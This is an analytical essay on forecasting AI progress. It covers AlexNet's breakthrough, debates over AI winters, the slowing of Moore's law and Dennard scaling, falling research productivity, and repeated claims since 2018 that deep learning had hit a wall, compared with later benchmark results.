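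The larger change came afterwards. Several laboratories soon reached error rates of 12 to 14 percent with much simpler systems than Cambridge's, and IBM reached 8.0 percent in 2015. *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Sercu and colleagues, 2016) reported 6.6 percent. IBM's researchers estimated human error at around 4 percent.

### What was new in 2012

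AlexNet was a convolutional network, an old design that Kunihiko Fukushima had anticipated and LeCun had trained with back-propagation by 1990. Researchers had used such networks to detect faces and pedestrians for two decades, but those networks usually had only two convolutional layers. AlexNet had five, followed by three fully connected layers, and 60 million parameters.

There was far more data to train the network on. Most earlier collections of labelled images contained only tens of thousands. Computing power had also become affordable, and two graphics processors trained it in five or six days.

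Some of the training techniques were recent as well. AlexNet's units passed positive signals unchanged and blocked negative ones. Their slope was therefore 1 whenever they were active, so corrections shrank much less as they passed back through the layers. In a smaller experiment, a network with these units reached a set level of training error six times faster than one with S-shaped units. Another technique, dropout, randomly switched off half the units in two layers during training, which kept units from depending on particular other units. The team also cropped and mirrored the photographs to create more training examples.

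The credit is hard to divide among these changes, but the contest results show that neither more data nor a graphics processor was enough. All the teams had the same photographs, and the best hand-designed system in 2012 still had an error rate of 26.2 percent. Amsterdam's team used a graphics processor in 2011 to train a classifier on hand-designed features, and its classification error was 31.0 percent. Averaging several networks helped AlexNet, but a single network had an error rate of 18.2 percent, still 8 points lower than the runner-up's.

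The most likely explanation is that the ingredients depended on each other. A large network needed ImageNet's photographs to learn from and graphics processors to finish training in a reasonable time. Without dropout and the altered photographs, it would have fit its training examples too closely and done badly on new ones.

The engineers who designed the older features had been right to measure edges. AlexNet's first layer learned to detect patches of colour and edges at different angles, much as SIFT and HOG measure edge directions. But its later layers learned to combine these simple patterns, and hand-designed systems had no equally effective way to do that.

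### Did the winters have mathematical causes?

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar argue that the leading methods before each winter faced formal barriers as well as commercial trouble. They distinguish three kinds:

- *Representation:* the method cannot express the right answer, as with exclusive-or.
- *Computation:* finding the answer may take an impractical amount of work.
- *Statistics:* there are too few examples to guarantee good results on new cases.

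They call a method structurally fragile if at least two of these barriers apply at once, given the data and computing power available. In their view, such fragility was necessary for the collapses associated with the winters, but not sufficient. They say the theorems did not cause the winters by themselves, and that economics, hardware and institutions mattered too.

The evidence doesn't fully support even the claim of necessity. Expert systems, not neural networks, were the leading method of the 1980s, so vanishing gradients cannot explain why customers left. The paper gives an illustrative worst case for how much work it takes an expert system to match rules to facts, but DEC's main burden was paying people to keep the rules up to date. The paper also assumes that there was an AI winter in the 1970s, which Haigh disputes.

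The barriers would not have helped much in forecasting AlexNet. By the paper's rough calculation, classical theory requires about 32 million examples to guarantee the performance of a network with 10,000 weights. The same calculation gives about 190 billion examples for AlexNet's 60 million parameters, but AlexNet had 1.2 million photographs. It still performed well, though the statistical barrier meant that nobody could have guaranteed this in advance.

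The same caution applies to a 1992 result that deciding whether a network with two hidden units can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar acknowledge that this concerns the worst case and does not make every practical case hard. A forecaster who took such a theorem as proof that neural networks were a dead end would have repeated the mistake people made with *Perceptrons*.

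### Who saw it coming

Hinton, LeCun and a few others expected neural networks to succeed one day, partly because of studies of cats and monkeys. These had found that early areas of the visual system respond to edges and later ones to more specific shapes, which suggested that a layered network could learn to see in a similar way. But their expectation was not a forecast of when success would come. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, few people were prepared for the boom that followed.

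Even researchers who believed in deep learning were partly wrong about how it would succeed. They had concentrated on learning from unlabelled data, but AlexNet learned only from labelled photographs. Its inventors wrote that they still expected training first on unlabelled data to help.

They made a better forecast in the 2012 paper, writing that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". The contest's winning error rate fell from 16.4 to 3.57 percent in three years. They later credited better hardware, more layers and "a host of technical advances", so waiting alone was not quite enough. Bigger datasets mattered less than they had expected, since the 2014 winner used only the photographs the contest provided.

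The best advance warning came from speech recognition. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students spent a summer at Microsoft and within months matched a system that the company had been developing for more than a decade. Seide and colleagues published their results in 2011. Anyone who knew about this work had at least a year's notice that deep networks could beat a mature method on a difficult test, but still had to guess that the same would happen with images.

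Malik attended the workshop where the AlexNet team presented its winning results, and remembers specialists debating whether other groups could reproduce them and whether the method would work for object detection. He had earlier told Hinton that only results on real-world datasets would persuade the vision community. R-CNN showed a year later that the method worked for detection, and by 2014 almost every ImageNet team was using convolutional networks.

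### The length of the plateau and the choice of successor

The length of the stagnation depends on whether one counts slow progress on a benchmark or the neglect of a method. Object detection scores had been improving slowly for about three years when R-CNN appeared. Neural networks had been out of favour for much longer, apart from revivals after 1986 and in the mid-1990s, but it was mainly their reputation that suffered, and they became much better at reading digits during that time. A forecaster who used the decades of neglect to predict how long progress on a benchmark will stay slow would therefore get far too long an estimate, and one who used the three slow years to predict when a neglected method will recover would get far too short an estimate.

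Picking the successor in advance was also harder than it now seems. In 1996 the philosopher Andy Clark described three main approaches to AI: symbolic AI, neural networks and artificial life. Artificial life, as he defined it, included Brooks's insect-like robots and genetic algorithms, which try many solutions and recombine the better ones. Support vector machines were another candidate and for some years looked like the better choice.

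Looking for a weaker method that was improving quickly would have helped only a little. The best systems had an error rate below 0.3 percent on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and this was close to human performance. But vision researchers regarded MNIST as a toy problem, and programs like SHRDLU had given them good reason to discount success on toy problems. Good scores on a test that specialists already took seriously were more convincing, but neural networks achieved them for conversational speech only about a year before AlexNet.

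## What ended and what continued in Moore's law

AlexNet's inventors wrote in 2012 that faster graphics chips would improve their results. Ordinary processors had been gaining speed only slowly for several years, but the inventors were right, because only some of the trends that people call "Moore's law" had ended. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes Gordon Moore's remark that the name had come to cover almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

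Well-informed people can therefore contradict each other about whether the law still holds. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said it was dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, called it "alive and well". The table lists four of the quantities they might have meant.

| Quantity | Earlier trend | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor count and density | Doubled about every two years from the late 1970s | Slower since about 2000, but still rising |
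| Clock speed | From 740 kHz in 1971 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, about 30% a year | About 6 GHz at best by 2024, a rise of about 2% a year |
| Speed of a single program | Rose about 50% a year from 1986 to 2002 | Rises a few percent a year |
| Computation per dollar on AI chips | Doubled about every 2.5 years from the early 2010s | Doubled about every 1.7 years from 2023 to 2025 |

If hardware speed improves by 50 percent a year, a program that nobody rewrites runs 58 times faster after a decade, compared with a third faster at 3 percent a year. People who run ordinary programs have thus had a very different experience of the chip industry since the mid-2000s than AI laboratories have.

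### What Moore predicted

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and package over more of them, but also makes a defect more likely. At any given time, a certain number of components per chip therefore makes each component cheapest. In 1965 that number was about 50. It had been doubling every year, and Moore saw no reason for the doubling to stop for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the cost of making a component to fall by 90% within five years.

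Moore based his forecast on only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The forecast held up well enough that Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, asked where the growth had come from. Chips had become larger, but most of the gain came from packing components more densely. The lines on a chip had narrowed from 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, which by itself allows about 25 times as many components in the same area. Engineers had also reduced wasted space. Moore now expected the rate to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

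Moore attributed the popular version of his law, in which computer performance doubles every 18 months, to his Intel colleague Dave House, who combined the growing number of transistors with their growing speed. House's version could hold only while shrinking transistors also made them faster.

### Why smaller transistors used to be faster

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues explained how engineers could shrink a transistor and make it faster without making the chip hotter. They had to reduce the voltage along with the dimensions. A chip's switching power depends on its frequency f, its capacitance C (how much charge it takes to raise the voltage by one volt) and its voltage V:

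power = f × C × V²

Suppose that every length and the voltage shrink by a factor k.

1. A transistor takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit on the chip.
2. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulating layer. It falls to (1/k²) / (1/k) = 1/k.
3. The current also falls to 1/k. The time needed to switch is C × V divided by the current, or (1/k × 1/k) / (1/k) = 1/k, so the frequency can rise by a factor of k.
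4. Each transistor uses k × 1/k × 1/k² = 1/k² as much power.
5. With k² times as many transistors, the power per unit of area is k² × 1/k² = 1, the same as before.

A typical new generation of chips had a k of about 1.4. It had twice as many transistors, running 40 percent faster, and gave off no more heat. Each switching operation used 1/k³ as much energy as before, so performance per watt improved by a factor of about 2.8.

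The table shows what happens in each generation if the voltage instead stays constant, again with k = 1.4.

| | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed, clock speed rises | Voltage and clock speed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

By the figures in the middle column, a 100-watt chip would need 800 watts after three generations. Even at a constant clock speed, heat becomes a problem if all the transistors work at once.

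Leakage stopped the supply voltage from falling. A transistor switches on above a certain threshold voltage, but some current gets through even when it is off. As a rule of thumb, this leakage grows about tenfold for every 0.1 volts that designers lower the threshold, so lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 volts would let through about a hundred times as much current. This rate depends mainly on temperature, so making the transistor smaller does not help. Designers could have lowered the supply voltage and left the threshold alone, but the transistors would then have switched too slowly.

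The Shape of Code, a blog, describes a second leak. The insulating layer inside the transistor had become less than seven atoms thick, which was thin enough for electrons to pass straight through. In 2007 chipmakers began replacing it with a layer of hafnium oxide, which let transistors keep shrinking. The new material did not solve the threshold problem, and supply voltages stayed near one volt.

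Dennard scaling broke down over a few years. *Dennard scaling*, an online explainer, traces the first signs to Intel's Prescott chip of 2004 and dates the real break to about 2006. Since then, according to a speaker quoted by insideHPC, performance per watt has improved by a factor of about 1.3 per generation, down from 2.8. The newer figure is close to the 1.4 that the formula gives when the voltage is fixed.

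### The roadmap that expected 50 gigahertz

Chipmakers and their suppliers planned together through a regular report, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Until 2000, the roadmap assumed that clock speeds would double with every generation of chips. About half of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from faster transistors. The rest came from dividing each instruction into shorter steps, and the 2001 edition explained why engineers could not keep shortening them.

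Later editions repeatedly lowered the growth rate. The last column below applies each edition's rate to a 4.7 GHz chip, the 2007 edition's starting point.

| Edition | Expected growth in clock speed | Implied speed in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 17% a year | About 50 GHz |
| 2007 | 8% a year | About 15 GHz |
| 2011 | 4% a year | About 8 GHz |

The fastest desktop processors of 2022 ran at just under 6 GHz. Even the rate forecast in the 2011 edition was too high, but the comparison is rough because that edition also measured speed differently.

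The researcher Sebastian Nickel studied whether the industry had foreseen the trouble and found that experts had known about the physical problem for decades. Dennard warned in a 1974 paper that leakage below the threshold voltage would not shrink with the transistor. In 1995 he and two co-authors expected both kinds of leakage to cause relatively little trouble until 2004, which proved about right. The roadmap also discussed both kinds in 2001, but it did not list power consumption among the limits on clock speed until 2007, after speeds had stopped rising.

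This puzzled Nickel, who wrote to people in the industry to ask whether the roadmap had failed as a forecast or had only set ambitious targets until they clearly could not be met. Most of those who replied discussed only the technical causes. Only Dennard addressed the question. He would not say how much had been wishful thinking, but remarked that betting against Moore's law "was often a losing game". Nickel paused the project before finding out more.

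The roadmap stated that its figures were targets and that some needed solutions nobody had yet found. Setting a target can be sensible even when the industry will probably miss it, because suppliers need to prepare years ahead in case the industry meets it. A forecaster who reads such a target as a prediction will be too optimistic.

Knowing the mechanism was also not enough for someone reading about the two leaks in 2001 to predict that engineers would find a way around one but not the other. Work on new insulating materials had begun in the mid-1990s, and according to Nickel it took a lot of tinkering with unpredictable results.

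### Announcements that density had reached its limit

Forecasts about density more often erred in the other direction. In 1964, Moore attended a conference where Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 logic gates on a single wafer by 1974. Moore thought this ridiculous, but changed his mind when he plotted his own data a year later. WikiChip, an online encyclopedia of chips, reports that in his 1975 paper Moore expected the trend to reach its limits around 1985. The Chip Letter says only that he extended his trend line that far.

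In 1999 the roadmap identified a "Red Brick Wall", a set of problems without known solutions that could block further shrinking at 100 nanometres by 2005. Two years later it moved the expected date up from 2005 to 2003. Intel built Prescott with a 90-nanometre process in 2004, so the industry got past the wall more or less on time. But Dennard scaling began to fail with Prescott, so the industry did meet a serious obstacle at about the expected date. Clock speeds stopped rising, while density continued to increase.

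*Born 1965, Died 2018*, a 2003 article in the trade publication PropertyCasualty360, predicted that Moore's law would end in 2018. Intel's Mark Bohr joked that the end was always ten years away. Such jokes have made it easy to dismiss later warnings, some of which deserved to be taken more seriously. By 2018 Intel's processors had only about a fifteenth of the transistors that doubling every two years would have given them, which put them nearly eight years behind schedule. If the whole shortfall arose after 2000, when the slowdown began, the count was doubling about every three and a half years. The 2003 prediction was therefore wrong if "died" means that growth stopped, but a good guess if it means that chips no longer kept Moore's pace.

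The slowdown has continued. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a retrospective from about the end of 2025, finds that TSMC's 3-nanometre process raised the density of the densest chips by only about 35 percent. The next process was due to improve the density of SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, by less than 20 percent. The industry's current roadmap has also delayed its target for one key dimension from 2028 to 2033. The retrospective leaves open whether shrinking has hit a plateau or engineers have found easier gains elsewhere, for example by moving a chip's power wiring to its back.

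Names such as "3-nanometre" stopped matching any real length on the chip about two decades ago, so they don't help measure progress. Counting transistors per chip can hide a slowdown in density, because a larger chip holds more transistors. Intel's 8080 processor of the 1970s covered 20 square millimetres, and Apple's M1 Max covers 425.

### More processors instead of faster ones

Once faster clocks were no longer available, chipmakers used their extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. How much a program gains from this depends on how much of its work the cores can share. If that share is p and there are n cores, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up as

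1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

A program might need 100 minutes on one core, with 95 minutes of work that can be divided among several cores. On 64 cores, that work takes about one and a half minutes. The other five minutes remain, because each step has to wait for the one before. The program finishes in about six and a half minutes, roughly 15 times faster than on one core. With a million cores it would still need five minutes.

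| Share of the work that cores can divide | Speed-up on 64 cores | Speed-up with unlimited cores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 8.8 | 10 |
| 95% | 15.4 | 20 |
| 99% | 39.3 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 60.2 | 1,000 |

If idle cores draw as much power as busy ones, the program with 95 percent parallel work wastes about three-quarters of the energy. Chips can turn idle cores off, and often have to, because Dennard scaling has ended and they would overheat if every part ran at full speed. Programmers had to find the parallel work themselves, whereas higher clock speeds had helped old programs without any effort. The computer architect Hennessy (2020) gives Amdahl's law as the reason the "easy" multicore era ended.

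For most everyday software, then, nothing fully replaced the gains from rising clock speeds.

### Why neural networks gained

Neural networks were an exception because nearly all their work is parallel. AlexNet's second fully connected layer, for example, has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Each output needs a sum of 4,096 products, and no output depends on another in the same layer. A program that processes 1,000 examples together can calculate the resulting sums, about four million of them, in any order. It must still go through the layers one after another, but making a layer wider adds parallel work without adding steps. Larger networks therefore move further down the table above.

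Graphics chips already suited this kind of work, because drawing a scene means doing similar calculations for millions of pixels. AlexNet's inventors trained their network on two of these chips, a kind of hardware that had improved through parallelism while single processors barely got faster.

Ordinary processors also use little of their energy for arithmetic. According to Hennessy's slides from January 2026, multiplying two 16-bit numbers typically takes 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while controlling each instruction in a conventional processor takes 20 to 40 and fetching a number from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 or more. Chips designed for neural networks use one instruction for a large grid of multiplications, and pass each number along the grid so that they fetch it less often. In the second version of Google's AI chip, the TPU, calculation takes up 39 percent of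 the area and control takes up 2 percent. In a core of Intel's Skylake processor, calculation takes up 21 percent and control 30 percent.

Neural networks can also work with less precise numbers. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles how many calculations a chip can do per second, and common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds little or no room left to reduce the number of bits further. Hennessy also thinks the easy gains from specialised chips are largely used up.

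These gains were large compared with those from shrinking transistors. Computer architects have estimated that going from 12-nanometre to 3-nanometre transistors improves performance on typical AI workloads by at most 2.9 times on a chip of the same size, compared with the 8 times conventionally expected. If much of the remaining improvement in AI chips has come from specialisation and lower precision, it has come from changes that engineers can make only once.

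### What a dollar buys

The research institute Epoch AI estimated the performance per dollar of the AI chips that companies bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. After adjusting for inflation, it improved by an average of 49 percent a year, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. This is close to the long-run average of about 50 percent a year that Genewein and colleagues report for computing in general.

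The average includes a year and a half of near-stagnation up to mid-2024, when performance per dollar grew by only about 6 percent a year. It then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An analyst in mid-2024 could have used good data to show that progress had nearly stalled, just before one of the fastest improvements in the series. The pause ended when the product customers had been waiting for arrived, without a new paradigm or a physical breakthrough.

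Three years are too few to establish that the trend has accelerated. Growth calculated from only the first and last quarters is about 40 percent a year, which is lower than the fitted line's rate. The measured rate also depends on which chips are included. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does 17 times as much computation per dollar as its P100 did in 2016. The trend across all AI chips is a doubling every 2.5 years, or about a fivefold gain over the same six years.

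All these figures also use manufacturers' stated peak speeds. Between the second and seventh versions of Google's TPU, peak speed rose 50-fold, but the rate at which the chip can read its main memory rose only 12-fold, so work that depends on memory has sped up much less than the peak figures suggest. Prices are an imperfect measure too, because Nvidia's include a large profit margin, while those for Google's and Amazon's chips are closer to the cost of making them. If Nvidia had to cut its margin, computation would become cheaper without any technical progress.

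### The price of continuing

The steady growth in transistor counts required a growing research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Fisher and Severini cite a later version of this study.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers from spending, because they could not be counted directly. It adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, leaving out conglomerates' work unrelated to chips, and divides each year's total by the average income of American men with university degrees. A company that spent $100 million when that income was $50,000 would count as having 2,000 "effective researchers", even if much of the money went on equipment. The paper assumes that the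 results of this research grew at a constant rate, equivalent to doubling every two years. Since that rate stayed the same while the effort rose 18-fold, research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18. It halved about every ten years, somewhat faster than in the American economy as a whole.

The size of the fall depends on which research spending is counted. It is 8-fold if each company's research is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and 26-fold on a broader definition. It is 347-fold if only Intel is counted, mostly because Intel was so small in 1971, when it did 0.4 percent of the industry's research.

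Bloom and colleagues discuss several possible errors in their estimate of how far research productivity fell. If they missed research by early companies that later disappeared, effort rose by less than they think. Researchers may also duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number produces less than twice as many ideas. If results grew only with the square root of effort, the fall would be about 4-fold, which is still large. Unexpected help from other sciences would have raised measured productivity, so it cannot explain the decline.

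Intel's transistor counts fell short of the assumed constant growth in the later years, and correcting for this makes the estimated decline in productivity steeper. If density was doubling only every three and a half years by 2014, productivity had fallen by a factor of more than 30.

A stronger objection is that transistor counts are a poor measure of what researchers achieved. After the mid-2000s, many of them worked on saving energy, and others designed chips for graphics and AI. Computation per dollar might be a fairer measure, but its recent growth of 49 percent a year is only slightly faster than the 41 percent implied by doubling every two years. Constant research productivity would have required growth many times faster, so the conclusion that productivity fell largely holds by this measure too.

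The definition of productivity also makes the finding sound worse than it is. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, so a thousand extra transistors count for less each year. They admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title. They also suggest that productivity may have fallen so quickly because the industry expanded its research so quickly, using up the easy ideas sooner than a slower expansion would have.

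Research expenses were growing, and Moore also observed that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Chipmakers could pay for both because their sales grew. If sales had stalled in the 1990s, Moore's law might have slowed much earlier, even with the same physics.

### Which quantity to compare with AI

The most relevant measure of how much computation AI developers will be able to afford is computation per dollar, on chips and workloads like the ones they use. Transistor density matters only as one contributor to it, and clock speed hardly matters at all. The end of clock-speed growth is therefore not evidence that AI is about to run out of computation, as the years since 2006 have shown.

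Improvements in computation per dollar explain only part of the growth in AI. The computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, mostly because companies bought more chips and ran them for longer. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* adds that developers who are short of time but not money will care more about each chip's peak speed than its price. Shortages of power or memory could also keep developers from using chips they can afford.

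Clock speed is a better comparison for what happens when one source of improvement in AI runs out. When clock speeds stalled, parallel chips made up for it in neural networks but not in most other software. A forecaster who expects a similar substitution in AI, for instance that other kinds of training will compensate if pre-training stops producing gains, has to say which tasks the substitute will suit.

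Choosing neural networks as the example also introduces a selection effect. They may have displaced other methods partly because they could use the hardware that was still improving. A method that needed ever faster single processors would have stalled after 2006, and few people would now remember it as a promising approach to AI.

How long computation per dollar can keep improving depends on where the recent gains came from. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* collects the performance, size and price of many AI chips, but to separate the causes, someone would need to run the same training job on each generation of chips since 2012, first with a fixed number format and then with the best format for each chip, and record the energy use, manufacturing cost and price. If most of the gain disappeared when the format was fixed, the trend would probably slow soon, since there are few bits left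 to remove. If the gain remained and had grown along with the number of transistors, the main concern would be the slowing growth in transistor density. If the gain came mainly from better design, the past decade would be a poor guide to the future, because there is no roadmap for design improvements.

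## Recent claims that AI had hit a wall, and what followed

Critics have announced several times since 2018 that deep learning was close to its limits. These claims are a better test of the three views than the older episodes are, because the critics made them in writing before anyone knew the outcome. Some critics expected funding to collapse, some thought larger models would stop improving, and some said only that the method would never lead to general intelligence. Rising test scores are strong evidence against a claim that models have stopped improving, but much weaker evidence about funding or general intelligence.

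### A winter forecast in 2018

In *AI winter is well on its way* (2018), the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski compared predicting an AI winter to predicting a stock-market crash. He was almost certain that a winter would come, "perhaps sooner rather than later", but set no date. Some of his evidence concerned the mood in the field, such as the fact that Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of deep learning, tweeted 0.8 times a day in 2016 but fewer than 0.3 times a day in 2018.

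His technical argument was that image classifiers no longer gained much from extra computation. He thought more computation would help only with far more data, which in practice existed only in simulated games. He saw self-driving cars as the method's most visible failure. Nvidia's test car could not go ten miles without a person taking over, and an Uber car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) reported similar fears and recalled Elon Musk's 2015 promise of a fully autonomous car by 2018. Around the same time, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning* that the method "may well be approaching a wall".

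Piekniewski was right that image classification had little left to gain, since the winning ImageNet error rate had already fallen to 2.25 percent. But results on a nearly solved test do not show whether a method can still improve at other tasks. He had also overlooked text, which was plentiful outside games. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on text in 2020, and researchers at the company found that such models kept improving with more data. No general collapse in funding followed, but his forecast cannot be proven wrong because it gave no date.

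### Marcus's essay of 2022

Marcus made the phrase famous with his *Nautilus* essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (2022). He was more careful in the text than in the title, writing that "we may already be running into scaling limits" on measures such as toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. When he and a colleague gave GPT-3 a story in which someone poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, it had the person drink the mixture and die. He also cited a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. He expected progress to require combining neural networks with explicit symbols.

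GPT-4 came out a year later. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, GPT-3 had scored 44 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4 scored 86 percent. On HumanEval, a coding test, the score rose from zero to 67 percent. AI was therefore not close to a limit on these tests in 2022.

Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to general intelligence. That fairly describes his larger argument, which better test scores cannot refute. But the essay also suggested that returns might already be diminishing, which has held up poorly on most of the measures people track. Bill Gates made a similar claim in 2023, when he told a German newspaper that scalable AI had "reached a plateau", according to Futurism's *Long Way to The Top*.

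### Pre-training in November 2024

The next round of claims was narrower and came partly from inside the industry. The Information reported that improvement in large language models appeared to be slowing, and that OpenAI was changing its strategy in response. Bloomberg then reported that OpenAI's new model, code-named Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes, notably on unfamiliar coding questions. According to the report, which NDTV carried as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, Google's next Gemini model was also disappointing its makers, and Anthropic's 3.5 Opus had beaten its predecessor, but not by as much as it should have given its size and cost.

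Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had championed scaling, told Hu and Tong (2024) for their article *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Hu and Tong wrote that developers were having trouble because they had used up the easily accessible data, large runs were prone to hardware failures, and power was short.

Most of this evidence came from anonymous employees, who described results that fell short of plans, and a model can fall short of plans and still improve on its predecessor. The named sources also had interests at stake. Garrison Lovely pointed out in The Obsolete Newsletter that Sutskever's new company had far less money than its rivals and stood to gain if size mattered less. Executives at the large laboratories denied any plateau, but a columnist in the Taipei Times (2024) remarked that such denials were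 to be expected from them.

Lovely also noted that headlines had confused shrinking returns to larger pre-training runs, which the reports suggested, with deep learning as a whole hitting a wall. Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* likewise argued that pre-training was only one part of building a model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* opened by claiming that language models seemed to have hit a ceiling, and supported this with a chart of different companies' models converging on similar MMLU scores. But GPT-4 had already scored 86 percent on that benchmark, which left little room for later models' scores to diverge.

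### The reaction to GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, *New Scientist* wrote that its "modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down", and the *Financial Times* asked, "Is AI hitting a wall?" In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked whether AI was about as good as it would get for a while. In *Is AI Winter Upon Us?* (2025), an Advisor Perspectives columnist revisited his January warning to investors to brace for an "AI winter" that year. He meant that tangible progress would slow, though investment might not, which is usually called a plateau rather than a winter.

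Obsolete replied that people were comparing GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. Frequent releases make steady progress look small. If capability rises by 15 points a year on some scale, someone who waits 30 months for a new model sees a jump of 37.5 points, while someone who gets one every two months sees jumps of 2.5 points.

The *New Scientist* reporter told Obsolete that he had MMLU and HumanEval in mind, where GPT-5 gained fewer points over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. Both tests have a maximum score of 100 percent, so the gains had to shrink. But on HumanEval, GPT-4 cut the share of failed problems about threefold, from 100 to 33 percent, and GPT-5 cut it fivefold, from 33 to 6.6 percent.

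Obsolete's best evidence came from METR, a research organisation that estimates a model's *time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's original tasks, the horizon was nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Obsolete interpreted the smaller growth factor between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as a relative slowdown. But GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, which itself came 34 months after GPT-3, so the horizon doubled slightly faster in the second period (every 6.1 months) than in the first (every 6.7 months).

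### What later measurements recorded

| Claim | Measure at the time | Measure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2018: signs of a "huge decline in deep learning" | ImageNet error 2.25% (2017) | MMLU 44% in 2020 and 86% in 2023 |
| March 2022: possible "scaling limits" | MMLU 44%, HumanEval 0% (GPT-3) | 86% and 67% (GPT-4, March 2023) |
| November 2024: gains from pre-training have plateaued | Capabilities Index 142.7 (o1, December 2024) | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) and 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
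| August 2025: "Is AI hitting a wall?" | Capabilities Index 150, time horizon 3.6 hours (GPT-5) | Index 167, time horizon at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026) |

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale, so it can compare models even when no single test suits them all. The best score rose by about 11 points a year between o1 and GPT-5, and by about 16 points a year over the next 13 months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the trend since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, almost twice the rate before then. People who were disappointed in August 2025 had therefore lived through a somewhat slow stretch, though progress was still faster than in the 21 months before o1.

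Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test in which a system must work out the rule behind a few coloured grids, rose more sharply, from 3.0 percent in May 2025 to 92.5 percent in July 2026. The test had looked almost impossible for language models. However, scores on a single benchmark can jump once developers learn what it requires, so the index is better evidence about the general pace of progress.

METR's figures also point to rapid progress, but they have become harder to interpret. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) uses a new set of tasks, on which GPT-4's horizon is 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's is 214 minutes. That is a 61-fold increase, compared with 27-fold on the original tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling problem, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the latest figure is best read as a lower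 bound.

### How reasoning models took over part of the improvement

OpenAI had already released a preview of o1, its first *reasoning model*, when the reports of November 2024 appeared. Such a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers take a pre-trained language model and give it a further stage of training by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts:

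1. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with known solutions or code with tests.
2. The model writes many step-by-step attempts at each problem.
3. The program marks the results right or wrong.
4. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make steps like those in the successful attempts more likely.

The model can keep producing new attempts after developers run short of new human text. But Hu and Tong report that o1's training also used data and feedback from PhDs and industry experts.

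A reasoning model can also use more computation when it answers, by thinking for longer or by trying several solutions and choosing the best. Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, and that it can recognise a correct solution. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of success on one attempt | Attempts needed for an even chance |
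|---|---|
| 10% | 7 |
| 1% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 693 |

Ten times as much computation brings problems ten times harder within reach, but each roughly equal rise in score requires multiplying the computation again. A chart that OpenAI published with o1 showed this pattern, and Lovely noted that the company had left the amounts of computation off the axis. OpenAI charged six times as much for o1-preview as for GPT-4o.

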